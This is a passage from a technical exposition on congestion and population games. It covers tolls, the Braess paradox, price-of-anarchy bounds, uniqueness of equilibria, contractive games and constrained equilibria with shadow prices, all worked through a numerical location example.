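The size of the uncounted harm comes from the slope of the total payoff W(x) = x₁F₁(x) + … + xₙFₙ(x). In the location game,

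∂W/∂xᵢ = vᵢ − pᵢ(xᵢ) − xᵢpᵢ′(xᵢ),

where pᵢ′ is the slope of the price. The first two terms are the agent's own payoff. The last is the harm to others, since each of the xᵢ agents already there pays pᵢ′ more per unit of newcomers. At the equilibrium it is 40 × 0.3 = 12 at A, 60 × 0.1 = 6 at B, and zero at C, where there is nobody to harm. An agent who left A for C would lose 4 and spare the others 12.

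More options can even make everybody worse off. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, explain this with an example by Braess. Drivers can take either of two routes between two towns. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x hours if a share x of all drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes one hour. On one route the narrow road comes first, and on the other it comes last. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone's journey takes 1½ hours.

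If engineers now build an instant shortcut between the midpoints of the two routes, a driver can use both narrow roads and no wide one. In the new equilibrium every driver does this, and each journey takes two hours. The potential, which is minus the area under the delay curves, rises from −1.25 to −1. Opening a new option cannot lower the maximum of the potential, because all the old distributions are still available, but it can lower the total payoff at equilibrium.

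### Tolls

A planner can correct the problem by charging each agent for the harm they do to others. In the example, the KKT conditions for maximising W are 20 − 0.6a = 14 − 0.2b = 4 − 0.2c, which give (30, 60, 10). At that distribution, each agent's harm to others is 30 × 0.3 = 9 at A, 60 × 0.1 = 6 at B and 10 × 0.1 = 1 at C. Charging these amounts as tolls reduces the payoffs from 11, 8 and 3 to 2 at all three locations, so no agent gains by moving and (30, 60, 10) is an equilibrium.

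With the tolls, each agent gets 2 instead of 8, so the agents are worse off unless they get the money back. The tolls bring in 30 × 9 + 60 × 6 + 10 × 1 = 640. Shared equally, that is 6.4 each, so everyone ends up with 8.4, which is more than the 8 they had without tolls. When everyone must go somewhere, only the differences between tolls affect behaviour, so tolls of 8, 5 and 0 would work just as well.

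Tolls can also vary with the load, so the planner can set them without knowing what the locations are worth to anyone. The toll at a location is then its current load times the slope of its price. If the population starts at (40, 60, 0), the tolls are 12, 6 and 0, and the payoffs after tolls are −4, 2 and 4, so agents leave A and some go to C. Sandholm shows that such tolls turn any population game with smooth payoffs into a potential game whose potential is the total payoff of the original game.

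In the three-location circle from the previous section, which has no potential, one more agent at location 1 lowers the payoffs at locations 1 and 3, so the toll at location 1 is x₁ + x₃. The payoff there after the toll is −(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and the payoffs at the other two locations follow the same pattern. An extra agent at any location now lowers the payoff at each of the others by 1, so externality symmetry holds.

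In some games the tolls would be pointless. Suppose that multiplying all loads by a factor s always multiplies every payoff by sᵏ. Mathematicians call such payoffs homogeneous of degree k. A newcomer at location i changes the payoffs of everyone already present by a total of

x₁ ∂F₁/∂xᵢ + … + xₙ ∂Fₙ/∂xᵢ.

By externality symmetry, an agent's total effect on the others' payoffs equals the rate at which Fᵢ changes when all the loads grow in proportion, which is kFᵢ. The agent's own payoff is Fᵢ, so adding the agent changes the total payoff by (k + 1)Fᵢ. Sandholm concludes that the total payoff is k + 1 times the potential. If k is greater than −1, the distribution that maximises one also maximises the other.

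In the example, this would happen if all three locations had the same value. Only the prices would then matter, and each is proportional to its load. The equilibrium loads would be about 14.3, 42.9 and 42.9, with a price of 4.29 everywhere. The toll at each location is load times slope, which equals the price, so it would also be 4.29 everywhere and would not change anyone's choice. For roads, the condition is that every delay is proportional to the same power of traffic, as Dafermos and Sparrow found in 1969. A road that takes some time even when empty breaks the condition, and so do differences in value between locations.

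When payoffs are homogeneous, maximising the potential also maximises total payoff, but not every equilibrium is good. In the two-option game with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the even split is an equilibrium with the lowest potential and the lowest total payoff.

### How much worse the equilibrium can be

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this kind of worst-case comparison in 1999. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio is at most 4/3 if the delay on every road is a linear function ax + b of its traffic x, with a and b nonnegative. This bound holds however large the network is and however many different trips people make.

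Two parallel roads are enough to reach the bound of 4/3. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road and the average time is an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be three quarters of an hour. The Braess example also reaches 4/3, with journeys of two hours in equilibrium and 1½ hours at the optimum. The bound also implies that, with linear delays, closing roads can shorten the journeys of drivers who all make the same trip by at most a quarter.

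Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008), in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*, give a short proof. Let x be the equilibrium traffic, y any other pattern, and cᵢ the delay on road i. If delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium levels, y could not cost less than x, so

Σ xᵢcᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ Σ yᵢcᵢ(xᵢ) = Σ yᵢcᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ yᵢ(cᵢ(xᵢ) − cᵢ(yᵢ)).

The last term matters only for roads with less traffic in y than in x. On a graph of such a road's delay against its traffic, the rectangle with width xᵢ and height cᵢ(xᵢ) has an area equal to the road's total cost in equilibrium. The part of the rectangle above the delay line is a triangle with at most half the rectangle's area. The product yᵢ(cᵢ(xᵢ) − cᵢ(yᵢ)) is the area of a smaller rectangle inside that triangle, which fills at most half of it. The last sum is therefore at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost, so the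 cost of y is at least three quarters of the equilibrium cost, which gives the ratio 4/3.

The bound applies to total cost, not to total payoff (values minus prices). In the three-location example, if the cost of a location is defined as 20 minus its payoff, the total cost is 1,200 at the equilibrium and 1,160 at best, a ratio of 1.03. If every value were lower by 8, nobody's choice would change, but the total payoff would be 0 at the equilibrium and 40 at best, so no bound on the ratio of payoffs holds in general. The geometric proof still limits the difference to a quarter of the total prices that agents pay in equilibrium. Here that limit is (480 + 360)/4 = 210, and the actual difference is 40.

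The requirement that a and b not be negative also matters. In games with a finite number of players, the corresponding bound is 5/2. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that if the coefficients can be negative, the ratio in these games has no upper limit, even when every delay is positive and rises with traffic at all the loads that can occur. This is true even with only two players who have two options each.

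Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio can be larger when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If the second of the two parallel roads takes xⁿ hours instead of x, the ratio grows without limit as n rises. For delays that are polynomials with non-negative coefficients, the worst ratio is 1.626 for degree two, 1.896 for degree three and 2.151 for degree four, the degree that traffic engineers usually use. Roughgarden and Tardos also prove that, for any delays that never fall as traffic grows, total travel time at equilibrium is no more than the lowest possible total travel time for twice as much traffic.

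The ratio in realistic road networks is much lower than these worst cases. Correa and colleagues cite simulations in which it was never above 1.15. They point out that even an empty road takes time to drive, and that this time does not depend on other drivers' choices. In Los Angeles, the most congested American city in the 2005 figures they cite, journeys took 1.75 times as long as on empty roads. If no road took more than 1.75 times as long to drive as when empty, the same geometric argument would lower the degree-four bound from 2.151 to about 1.3.

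The 4/3 bound still holds and is the best possible for linear delays. Wang and colleagues describe how the ratio varies with the amount of traffic. Under general conditions, it approaches 1 when traffic is very light or very heavy. In between, it rises and falls, with kinks where drivers start or stop using particular routes.

Drivers who don't insist on the fastest route can sometimes do much better than in equilibrium. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, consider ten copies of the two-road example in a row. In equilibrium everyone takes the variable road each time, and the journey lasts ten hours. Suppose instead that a navigation app sends each driver down the fixed road once, a tenth of them at each stage. Each variable road then takes 0.9 hours, and the whole journey takes 9.1. A driver who ignored the app and always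 took the variable road would need 9 hours, so everyone is within about 1 per cent of the fastest route and saves 9 per cent compared with the equilibrium.

Cheng and Jiang prove that, with linear delays, if drivers accept routes slower than the fastest by a small fraction ε, total travel time can be higher or lower than at equilibrium by a fraction of at most about √ε. It can fall by a quarter only if drivers accept routes that take 50% longer than the fastest.

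## When the equilibrium distribution is unique

The three-location example has only one equilibrium, (40, 60, 0), because its potential is concave and has a single maximiser. In general, all equilibria have the same loads if the price at every location strictly increases with its load, meaning that any extra load raises the price at least slightly.

### Two proofs

One proof that equilibrium loads are unique uses the potential. When prices strictly rise with load, each extra unit of load adds more area under the price curve than the one before. The potential subtracts this area, so it is strictly concave in the loads. If two equilibria had different loads, the distribution halfway between them would have a higher potential than either, which is impossible because both maximise the potential.

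In the example, (50, 50, 0) and (30, 70, 0) both have a potential of 1,200. The point halfway between them, (40, 60, 0), has a potential of 1,220.

The other proof compares payoffs directly. Suppose that there is one type and that x and y are different equilibria. Both have total mass M, so between x and y some location i gains agents and some location j loses them. Location i is in use at y, so Fᵢ(y) ≥ Fⱼ(y). Location j is in use at x, so Fⱼ(x) ≥ Fᵢ(x). The price at i is higher at y than at x, and the price at j is lower. Therefore

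Fᵢ(y) < Fᵢ(x) ≤ Fⱼ(x) < Fⱼ(y) ≤ Fᵢ(y),

and the payoff at i would have to be less than itself.

This argument doesn't need a potential or even continuous prices, though without continuity there may be no equilibrium. It also works if only one of the two prices is strictly increasing, so one location may have a constant price. For instance, if one road always takes an hour and the other slows down with traffic, there is only one equilibrium. But agents must be free to move between i and j, which a shared capacity limit could prevent, and they must be divisible. If a single indivisible agent chooses between two identical locations, there are two equilibria.

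With several types, the agents gained at one location and those lost at another may be of different types, so we have to choose the two locations more carefully. Let G be the set of locations with higher loads at y than at x. The total mass in G is higher at y, so at least one type has more mass in G at y. That type must have gained agents at some location i in G and lost agents at some location j outside G. The price rose at i but not at j, so applying the same chain of inequalities to this type's payoffs gives the same contradiction.

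### Loads, assignments and routes

With one type of agent, the loads are the distribution, so the distribution is unique. Individual agents' choices are not unique, because two groups of equal size can swap routes without disturbing the equilibrium, as Milchtaich (2003) points out in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*.

With several types, the loads are unique but the assignment may not be. Suppose 50 residents and 50 tourists choose between two identical beaches, where the price is 0.1 times the load. In every equilibrium, each beach has 50 people and a price of 5, but the 50 people on the first beach could be all residents, all tourists or any mixture.

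The loads are the same in every equilibrium, so the prices and each agent's payoff are too. The potential is the total value that agents get from their locations, before prices, minus the areas under the price curves. All equilibria have the same potential, and the areas depend only on the loads, so the total value is also the same.

Often the assignment is unique as well. Suppose again that 40 of the 100 agents in the three-location example value A at 16 instead of 20. The equilibrium loads are still 40, 60 and 0. At these loads the 40 agents would get 4 at A and 8 at B, so they all choose B. The other 60 must then split into 40 at A and 20 at B. If the 40 agents instead valued every location 5 more than the others do, both types would be indifferent between A and B, and any number of the 40 could be at A.

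For two types to swap places between A and B, both must be indifferent between them, so both must value A over B by exactly the same amount. Longer chains of swaps need a similar coincidence. If some agents of one type move from A to B, the same number of a second type from B to C, and the same number of a third type from C to A, no load changes, and nobody loses only if the three changes in value add up to zero. Milchtaich proves that such coincidences are exceptional when agents choose among parallel routes. An arbitrarily small change to the cost functions can make the assignment unique, and it stays unique under small enough further changes.

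When options overlap, as routes through a road network do, the loads on the roads are unique but the numbers of drivers on the routes may not be. Imagine 100 drivers travelling between two towns through a village, with identical northern and southern roads on each half of the journey. If delays strictly increase with traffic, each road carries 50 drivers at equilibrium. The four routes could carry 25 drivers each, or 50 drivers could take the northern road on both halves while the other 50 take the southern road on both. The model therefore predicts the traffic on every road, but not how many drivers use each route.

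In his later paper on potentials, Milchtaich deals with this by treating the list of road loads as the population state. The possible lists form a convex set, and the potential is strictly concave in them, so exactly one is an equilibrium. Sometimes only the delays are unique. In *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (2026), drivers can choose between regular and priority use of a road. The delay on each road is the same in every equilibrium, but the split between regular and priority drivers can vary.

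### Prices that are flat in places

Road delays barely change until traffic is heavy, so strictly increasing prices are not always realistic. Suppose 100 agents choose between two locations that are each worth 10. The price at each is 2 up to a load of 60 and rises by 0.1 for each additional agent. Every split from (40, 60) to (60, 40) is an equilibrium, because both locations then have a payoff of 8. At (70, 30) the price at the first location is 3, so agents there would want to leave.

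In this example the equilibria form a line segment and all have the same prices. More generally, if prices are continuous and never fall as load rises, the equilibria form a convex set and all have the same prices. The set is convex because the equilibria maximise a concave potential, and a point between two maximisers of a concave function can't be lower than both. Wang and colleagues recall a short argument, for road networks, that the prices are equal. The potential is constant on the line between two equilibria. If the area under any price curve were below the straight line between its end values at some load in between, the potential would be higher there. So each area grows linearly between the two loads, which means that the price is constant there.

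When the prices are the same in all equilibria, so are the agents' payoffs. As Milchtaich notes, this depends on everyone facing the same price function, up to an additive constant. Suppose 60 of the 100 agents at the two beaches don't mind crowds, while the other 40 still lose 0.1 times the load. If each beach has 50 people, the 40 lose 5 each. But if the 60 all go to the first beach and the 40 to the second, the 40 lose only 4 each. Both are equilibria, since the 60 are indifferent between the beaches.

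### Agents who suffer differently from crowding

This problem disappears for simple choices among locations if everybody minds crowds at least a little. The argument with the set G used only the fact that the moving type's own price rose at i and did not rise at j, so the loads are still unique when each type has its own strictly increasing price function at each location. There may be no potential in this case, because an extra agent of one type can harm a second type more than an extra agent of the second type harms the first.

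Networks are different, because a driver who switches routes changes the traffic on several roads at once. Milchtaich gives an example with three groups of drivers who travel from one town to another. They can take a direct road or go through a village. Roads 1 and 2 lead to the village, and roads 3 and 4 lead on from it. The table gives his numbers, scaled up to 700 drivers, with times in minutes.

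| Group | Drivers | Only usable route through the village | Time on that route |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | Roads 2 and 3 | 6, plus 3 per hundred drivers on each road |
| Q | 200 | Roads 2 and 4 | 8 per hundred on road 2, plus 1 per hundred on road 4 |
| R | 200 | Roads 1 and 3 | 1 per hundred on road 1, plus 8 per hundred on road 3 |

On the direct road, everyone needs 6 minutes per hundred drivers. If group P takes the direct road and the others go through the village, every journey lasts 18 minutes. If the groups swap routes, every journey lasts 24 minutes. Nobody could save time by switching in either case, so both are equilibria, but everyone is worse off in the second. There are also equilibria in between, but Milchtaich shows that slightly different numbers make these two equilibria strict, meaning that anyone who switched would lose time.

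Such examples require drivers who differ in how much extra traffic slows them down. If their times on each road differ only by a constant, the traffic on every road is unique. Milchtaich proves this by comparing two equilibria. In each, every driver's route is at least as fast as the route they use in the other. Adding these inequalities over all drivers cancels the constants and shows that the sum, over roads, of the change in traffic times the change in delay is at most zero. But if delays strictly increase with traffic, each term is positive unless the traffic on that road is the same in both equilibria, so the traffic must be the same on every road.

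Milchtaich's main theorem concerns networks with one origin and one destination, where each driver may have any strictly increasing delay function on each road. The equilibrium traffic on every road is unique for all such functions if the network has a single route, or two separate routes plus any number of extra paths that all connect the same two points. The same holds for networks made by joining several of these end to end. Every other network contains one of four small networks that allow several equilibria, such as the one with the village.

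The Braess network, in which a shortcut joins the midpoints of two routes, has a unique equilibrium in this sense, even though adding the shortcut can slow every driver down. *The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs* (2012) extends the theory to drivers who make different trips. For ring roads, it lists the smallest networks without the property, and every other ring without it contains one of them.

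The equilibrium can also be unique when there are a few large players, such as delivery companies, who can split their traffic. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) proves this for cases where each player's costs are smooth, convex and strictly increasing, and the possible splits form a polymatroid, a structure that limits how much each group of facilities can carry.

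### Prices that fall with use

If prices fall as the load grows, the chain of inequalities no longer holds, because a location becomes more attractive as it gains agents. This is why the two messaging systems with payoffs x₁ and x₂ had three equilibria.

A falling price doesn't always lead to several equilibria, though. Suppose 100 agents choose between location A, with payoff 20 − 0.3a, and a café with payoff 2 + 0.1b, where customers like company. The payoff at A minus the payoff at the café is 8 − 0.2a, which is positive when fewer than 40 agents are at A and negative when more are, so (40, 60) is the only equilibrium. When an agent moves from A to the café, the café's payoff rises by 0.1 but A's rises by 0.3, so a further move becomes less attractive.

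### Contractive games

This example suggests a condition that uses neither a potential nor rising prices. A game is contractive if, for any two distributions x and y,

(y₁ − x₁)(F₁(y) − F₁(x)) + … + (yₙ − xₙ)(Fₙ(y) − Fₙ(x)) ≤ 0.

Each term is the number of agents a location gains times the rise in its payoff. The condition requires that when agents move, payoffs rise on average at least as much at the locations they leave as at those they join. The game is strictly contractive if the sum is negative whenever x and y differ.

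Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) studied these games as "stable games" in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*. They describe the condition as "self-defeating externalities", since moving to a location reduces its advantage. Sandholm later called the games contractive because, if two populations start from different distributions and both change in the direction of their payoffs, the distance between them never grows. These payoffs are monotone operators with the sign reversed. A game with a potential is contractive exactly when the potential is concave.

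A strictly contractive game has at most one equilibrium. Suppose x and y are both equilibria. By Sandholm's frozen-payoff test, y would not collect a larger total than x at the payoffs of x, and x would not collect a larger total than y at the payoffs of y:

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)Fᵢ(y) ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(Fᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(x)) ≥ 0. In a strictly contractive game, this holds only if x = y.

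If a game is contractive but not strictly so, its equilibria form a convex set. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that in such a game x is an equilibrium exactly when Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ(y) ≤ 0 for every distribution y. Each y gives one linear inequality in x, so if two distributions satisfy them all, so does any weighted average of the two.

The circle of three locations with payoffs −(x₁ + x₂), −(x₂ + x₃) and −(x₃ + x₁) has no potential, but it is strictly contractive. Write zᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for the change at location i. The sum in the definition is

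−(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₁).

The total mass doesn't change, so z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 0. Squaring this shows that the three pairwise products add up to minus half the sum of the squares. The whole expression is therefore −½(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²), which is negative unless every zᵢ is zero. So the only equilibrium is the even split, where every payoff is −⅔.

Hofbauer and Sandholm give a simple sufficient condition for a game to be contractive. At every location, an extra agent must lower the payoff there by at least the average of two totals. The first is the total absolute effect of that agent on payoffs at other locations. The second is the total absolute effect on the payoff at this location when one agent is added at each of the other locations in turn. In the circle, an extra agent lowers the payoff at its own location by 1. Each location also has an effect of size 1 on one neighbour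 and receives an effect of size 1 from the other, so both totals are 1 and the condition holds with equality.

The equilibrium stays unique when small one-way effects are added. Suppose that in the three-location example the queue at A obstructs people at B, so each agent at A lowers the payoff at B by 0.05, but agents at B don't affect A. The game no longer has a potential, but it is still strictly contractive, as it would be for any such effect up to about 0.36. The only equilibrium has about 45.7 agents at A and 54.3 at B, each with a payoff of 6.3. More generally, Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that a potential requires exact equalities between effects, which a small change usually destroys, whereas strict contractivity requires only strict inequalities, which survive small changes. Smith and Dafermos relied on this property in their work on road networks without symmetry.

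The condition also limits how much the payoff at a location can rise with its load. In the three-location example, if the price at B fell as the load at B grew, the game would be strictly contractive only if the price fell by less than 0.075 per agent. The limit would be 0.3 if A were the only other location, but it is lower here because agents can move to B from A and C at once. Drawing a quarter of the newcomers from A and three quarters from C raises the payoff at both by only 0.075 per newcomer.

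A game can have a unique equilibrium without being contractive. In rock-paper-scissors where a win gains w and a defeat loses l, the only equilibrium is for a third of the population to choose each option, whatever w and l are. The game is strictly contractive if w is greater than l, and not contractive if w is less than l. If they are equal, the sum in the definition is always zero.

### The cost of checking

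When each price depends only on its own load, the condition for uniqueness can be checked one price function at a time. If payoffs are linear but depend on several loads, testing a single matrix is enough, because one more agent has the same effect at every distribution. The condition is hard to check when payoffs are nonlinear and depend on several loads, because the effect of a shift then depends on the starting distribution, and there are infinitely many starting distributions.

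*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for games with finitely many players, each of whom chooses from a continuous set. A game is monotone if the slopes of each player's payoff in that player's own choice satisfy the same kind of inequality that defines a contractive game. The paper proves that deciding whether a game is monotone is strongly NP-hard if the payoffs are polynomials and at least one player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own choice. A polynomial-time method for deciding this would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most theorists think is impossible. The proof builds on an earlier result that deciding whether a single cubic polynomial is convex on a box is NP-hard. A potential is also a single function, so checking whether it is concave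 can be just as hard.

Leon and colleagues also offer a practical way to prove that a game is monotone. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative anywhere, and a computer can search for such a sum by solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with efficient algorithms. If the search succeeds, the game is monotone. If it fails, one can try again with polynomials of higher degree. They prove that the search succeeds at some finite degree for every strictly monotone game, and that almost all monotone games are strictly monotone. The degree needed isn't known in advance and may be too high to be practical.

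In one test, certifying a two-player game with payoffs of degree four took about 0.05 seconds on a laptop. Searching for the monotone game closest to a given game of degree eight took 37.5 seconds. The paper quotes an estimate that sum-of-squares methods for degree four or six can currently handle only about a dozen variables. A location model with fifty locations and curved spillovers between them would be well beyond that limit, though it might still pass a simpler test, such as comparing each location's effect on itself with its effects on others.

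### How far errors move the equilibrium

Nobody knows payoffs exactly, so it matters whether a small error in them could lead to a very different equilibrium. If every price has a slope of at least s, an error of size e in the payoffs moves the equilibrium distribution by at most e/s. Both the error and the movement are measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences.

To see why, let x be the equilibrium for the payoffs F, and let y be the equilibrium for other payoffs G. Write Eᵢ = Gᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(y) for the errors at y, e for their size, and d for the distance between x and y. Since x is an equilibrium for F and y is one for G,

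Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)Fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)Gᵢ(y) ≥ 0.

Subtracting the first sum from the second, and replacing Gᵢ(y) by Fᵢ(y) + Eᵢ, gives

−Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)(Fᵢ(y) − Fᵢ(x)) ≤ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)Eᵢ.

The values cancel on the left, leaving the sum of (yᵢ − xᵢ)(pᵢ(yᵢ) − pᵢ(xᵢ)). Since every slope is at least s, this sum is at least s times the sum of the squares of yᵢ − xᵢ, which is sd². The right-hand side is at most de by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So sd² ≤ de, which gives d ≤ e/s.

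The payoffs G need not have a potential. Suppose a planner uses the original three-location example but overlooks that the queue at A gets in the way of people at B. At the true equilibrium, this makes the payoff at B wrong by about 2.3. The lowest price slope is 0.1, so the planner's prediction can be off by at most about 2.3/0.1 = 23. The planner predicts 40 agents at A and 60 at B, while the true equilibrium has 45.7 at A and 54.3 at B, so the prediction is off by a distance of 8.1. With several types, the same bound holds for the loads if the error at each location is the same for every type, as it is when the mistake is in a price function.

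The bound is weak when prices are nearly flat, and in that case the equilibrium really can be sensitive to small errors. Suppose 100 agents choose between two equally good locations, and each agent adds only 0.001 to the price of the location they choose. The unique equilibrium is an even split. If one location is instead worth 0.1 more than the other, the unique equilibrium puts everyone there. An error of 0.1 is small compared with a value of 10 or 20, but here it moves half the agents.

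The derivation used the price slopes only to show that a shift of size d changes the sum in the definition of a contractive game by at least sd². The bound therefore holds for any game with this property. In the circle of three locations, s is ½, so if location 1 becomes better by 0.1, the equilibrium can move by at most 0.2. It actually moves from an even split to about (0.37, 0.37, 0.27), a distance of 0.08.

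*A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) traces a bound of this kind to Dafermos in 1988 and proves a similar bound under a weaker condition. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses the e/s version for games in which players have private information.

### Continuous space

In some models, agents can settle anywhere on a line or plane instead of choosing from a list. Blanchet, Mossay and Santambrogio (2016) study one such model, based on earlier work by Beckmann, in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium for a Spatial Model of Social Interactions*. People benefit from meeting one another, but they pay to travel to meetings and compete for land. The model has a potential, which the equilibrium minimises in their version, but the potential is not convex in the usual sense.

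The difficulty comes from the way ordinary convexity averages two distributions. Suppose everyone lives near kilometre 0 in one distribution and near kilometre 10 in another. Their ordinary average puts half the people at each end. Each half must then travel about 10 kilometres to meet the other, so the average is worse than either compact town.

Displacement convexity, an idea from optimal transport, is convexity along paths that average people's positions instead. Each person moves in a straight line from their place in one distribution to their place in the other, with the places matched to minimise the total transport cost. Halfway along, everyone lives around kilometre 5, and the town is as compact as before. Blanchet and colleagues show that under mild conditions their potential is convex along these paths, so the equilibria are exactly its minimisers. If the potential is strictly convex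 along them, there is only one equilibrium.

Uniqueness also depends on the shape of the space. When Blanchet and colleagues place the same kind of economy on a circle, convexity fails and several equilibria can exist.

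## Linear constraints on where agents can go

In the three-location example, any agent can use any location, and the loads only have to add up to 100. Most real agents face further rules. Some car parks require a permit, a driver can only turn into a road that starts where the last one ended, and a train holds a limited number of passengers. These rules are linear, meaning that each is an equation or inequality between weighted sums of masses, with constant weights.

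When the total mass of agents is fixed, finitely many linear constraints on their distribution define a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides. For example, the possible distributions of 100 agents over A, B and C form a triangle. If at most 25 agents may use A, the triangle loses one corner and becomes a four-sided figure with corners (25, 75, 0), (25, 0, 75), (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100).

### Types, barred locations and routes

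With several types, the masses of each type t must add up to that type's fixed total, Mₜ, which is a linear constraint. If type t may not use location i, then xᵢᵗ = 0, which is also linear.

On a road network, the constraint is flow conservation. For each trip, the traffic entering a junction equals the traffic leaving it, except at the origin and destination. In the earlier network with a village, drivers chose between two roads on each half of the journey. Twenty such stages in a row would have 40 roads but more than a million routes. Flow conservation describes all the possible traffic patterns with one variable per road and one equation per junction. The potential depends only on the traffic on each road, so we can maximise it without listing the routes.

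The same equations cover other choices, such as staying at home, which a planner can represent as an imaginary road from origin to destination. Nagurney (2003) recounts in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* that Dafermos used abstract networks of this kind in 1976 to model people choosing where to live and work as well as how to travel.

### Agents who move over time

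A taxi driver makes a new choice after every ride, and the driver's next location depends on the passenger's destination. *Markov decision process routing games* (Calderone and Sastry, 2017) extends routing games to such agents. A Markov decision process models one decision-maker who repeatedly picks an action, receives a payoff and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. In these games, each agent in a continuum solves a Markov decision process instead of choosing a path.

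Li, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games*, write out a version with a fixed number of time steps. Let yₖ(s, u) be the mass of agents who are at location s at step k and take action u, and let P(s | s′, u) be the probability that action u at location s′ leads to s. If m(s) agents start at s, the masses must satisfy

Σᵤ y₁(s, u) = m(s) for every location s,

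Σᵤ yₖ₊₁(s, u) = Σₛ′ Σᵤ P(s | s′, u) yₖ(s′, u) for every location s and every step k before the last.

The second equation is flow conservation with chance added. The agents at s in the next step are those whose last action brought them there. Suppose 60 units of drivers wait at A for passengers, who are equally likely to want to go to A, B or C. Another 40 units set off empty from B for A, and nine tenths of them get there while the rest end up at C. The next step then starts with 20 + 36 = 56 units at A, 20 at B and 20 + 4 = 24 at C. Each driver's destination is random, but with a continuum of drivers the mass reaching each location is deterministic, so the equations stay linear.

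If the payoff of an action depends only on how many agents take it at that place and time, the potential is again a sum of areas, one under each payoff curve. To define an equilibrium, Li and colleagues use the Q-value of an action, which is its payoff now plus the expected value of the position it leads to, assuming the best choices from then on:

Qₖ(s, u) = rₖ(s, u) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, u) Vₖ₊₁(s′), where Vₖ(s) is the largest Qₖ(s, u) over all actions u.

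Here rₖ(s, u) is the payoff at the current masses, and at the last step the Q-value equals this payoff. In equilibrium, agents at each location and step take only actions with the highest Q-value. Maximising the potential under the flow equations gives such an equilibrium. The multiplier on the flow equation for location s at step k is Vₖ(s), the total payoff one more agent there could expect from then on. As before, the equilibrium is unique if the payoff of every action strictly falls as more agents take it.

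### A cap and its shadow price

Weighted averages preserve linear rules, so every polytope is convex, and a strictly concave potential still has only one maximiser on it.

Suppose a planner allows at most 25 agents at A. The old equilibrium, (40, 60, 0), exceeds this limit. The new maximiser is (25, 75, 0), which lowers the potential from 1,220 to 1,175. The payoffs are now 12.5 at A, 6.5 at B and 4 at C, which is empty.

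The KKT conditions now include a multiplier λ for the cap, which lowers the payoff at A:

12.5 − λ = 6.5 = μ.

So λ = 6. This is the shadow price of the cap, and if the planner allowed 26 agents at A, the maximum would rise by 5.8. If the planner instead replaced the cap with an entry fee of λ = 6 at A, agents would receive 6.5 at both A and B, and (25, 75, 0) would be an ordinary equilibrium. It would be the only one, since prices still strictly increase.

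A queue at the entrance to A can limit entry as a fee does. Once waiting is as bad for agents as paying a fee of 6, nobody gains by joining. In both cases every agent receives 6.5, or 650 in total. The fee also raises 150, which could be shared equally to bring everyone up to 8, as in the equilibrium without a cap, whereas with a queue the 150 is lost.

To enforce a minimum load, the planner pays a subsidy instead of charging a fee. If at least 10 agents must use C, the maximiser is (37.5, 52.5, 10), with payoffs of 8.75 at A and B and 3 at C, so the planner has to pay each agent 5.75 to go to C. Li and colleagues propose this method for keeping enough ride-share drivers in downtown Seattle. They prove that if a planner maximises the potential subject to the constraints and then pays or charges agents the multipliers, the equilibrium satisfies the constraints.

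A constraint on several locations leads to related fees at each of them. Suppose an agent at A uses two litres of water, an agent at B uses one, an agent at C uses none, and 120 litres are available. The constraint is 2a + b ≤ 120, and the maximiser is (27.5, 65, 7.5). Water has a shadow price of 4.25 per litre, so the fee is 8.5 at A and 4.25 at B. After fees, the payoff is 3.25 at all three locations.

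### Why linear rules always have multipliers

When constraints are curved, a maximum need not satisfy the KKT conditions. For example, the constraint (a − 25)² ≤ 0 is equivalent to a = 25, so exactly 25 agents use A and the maximiser is again (25, 75, 0). But the slope of (a − 25)² is zero at a = 25, so the constraint adds nothing to the first-order conditions, whatever its multiplier. Those conditions would then require 12.5 = 6.5, which is impossible. With the linear constraint a = 25, the conditions hold with a multiplier of 6, as before.

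Optimisers exclude such cases by assuming a regularity condition, called a constraint qualification. Linear constraints don't need one, because on a polytope the distribution can move a small distance in any direction that the slopes of the constraints permit. In *Side constrained traffic equilibrium models*, Larsson and Patriksson (1999) therefore assume a constraint qualification only when some constraint is non-linear.

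Multipliers always exist under linear rules, but they may not be unique. Suppose the planner caps A at 25 and B at 75. The maximiser is still (25, 75, 0). The planner can charge 6 at A and nothing at B, 8.5 at A and 2.5 at B, or any fees in between that differ by 6. If the fees were any higher, agents would prefer C. The lowest and highest fees at A measure the effect of changing its cap. Raising the cap by one lets an agent move from B to A, which raises the potential by about 6. Lowering it by one pushes an agent from A to C, since B is full, and lowers the potential by about 8.5.

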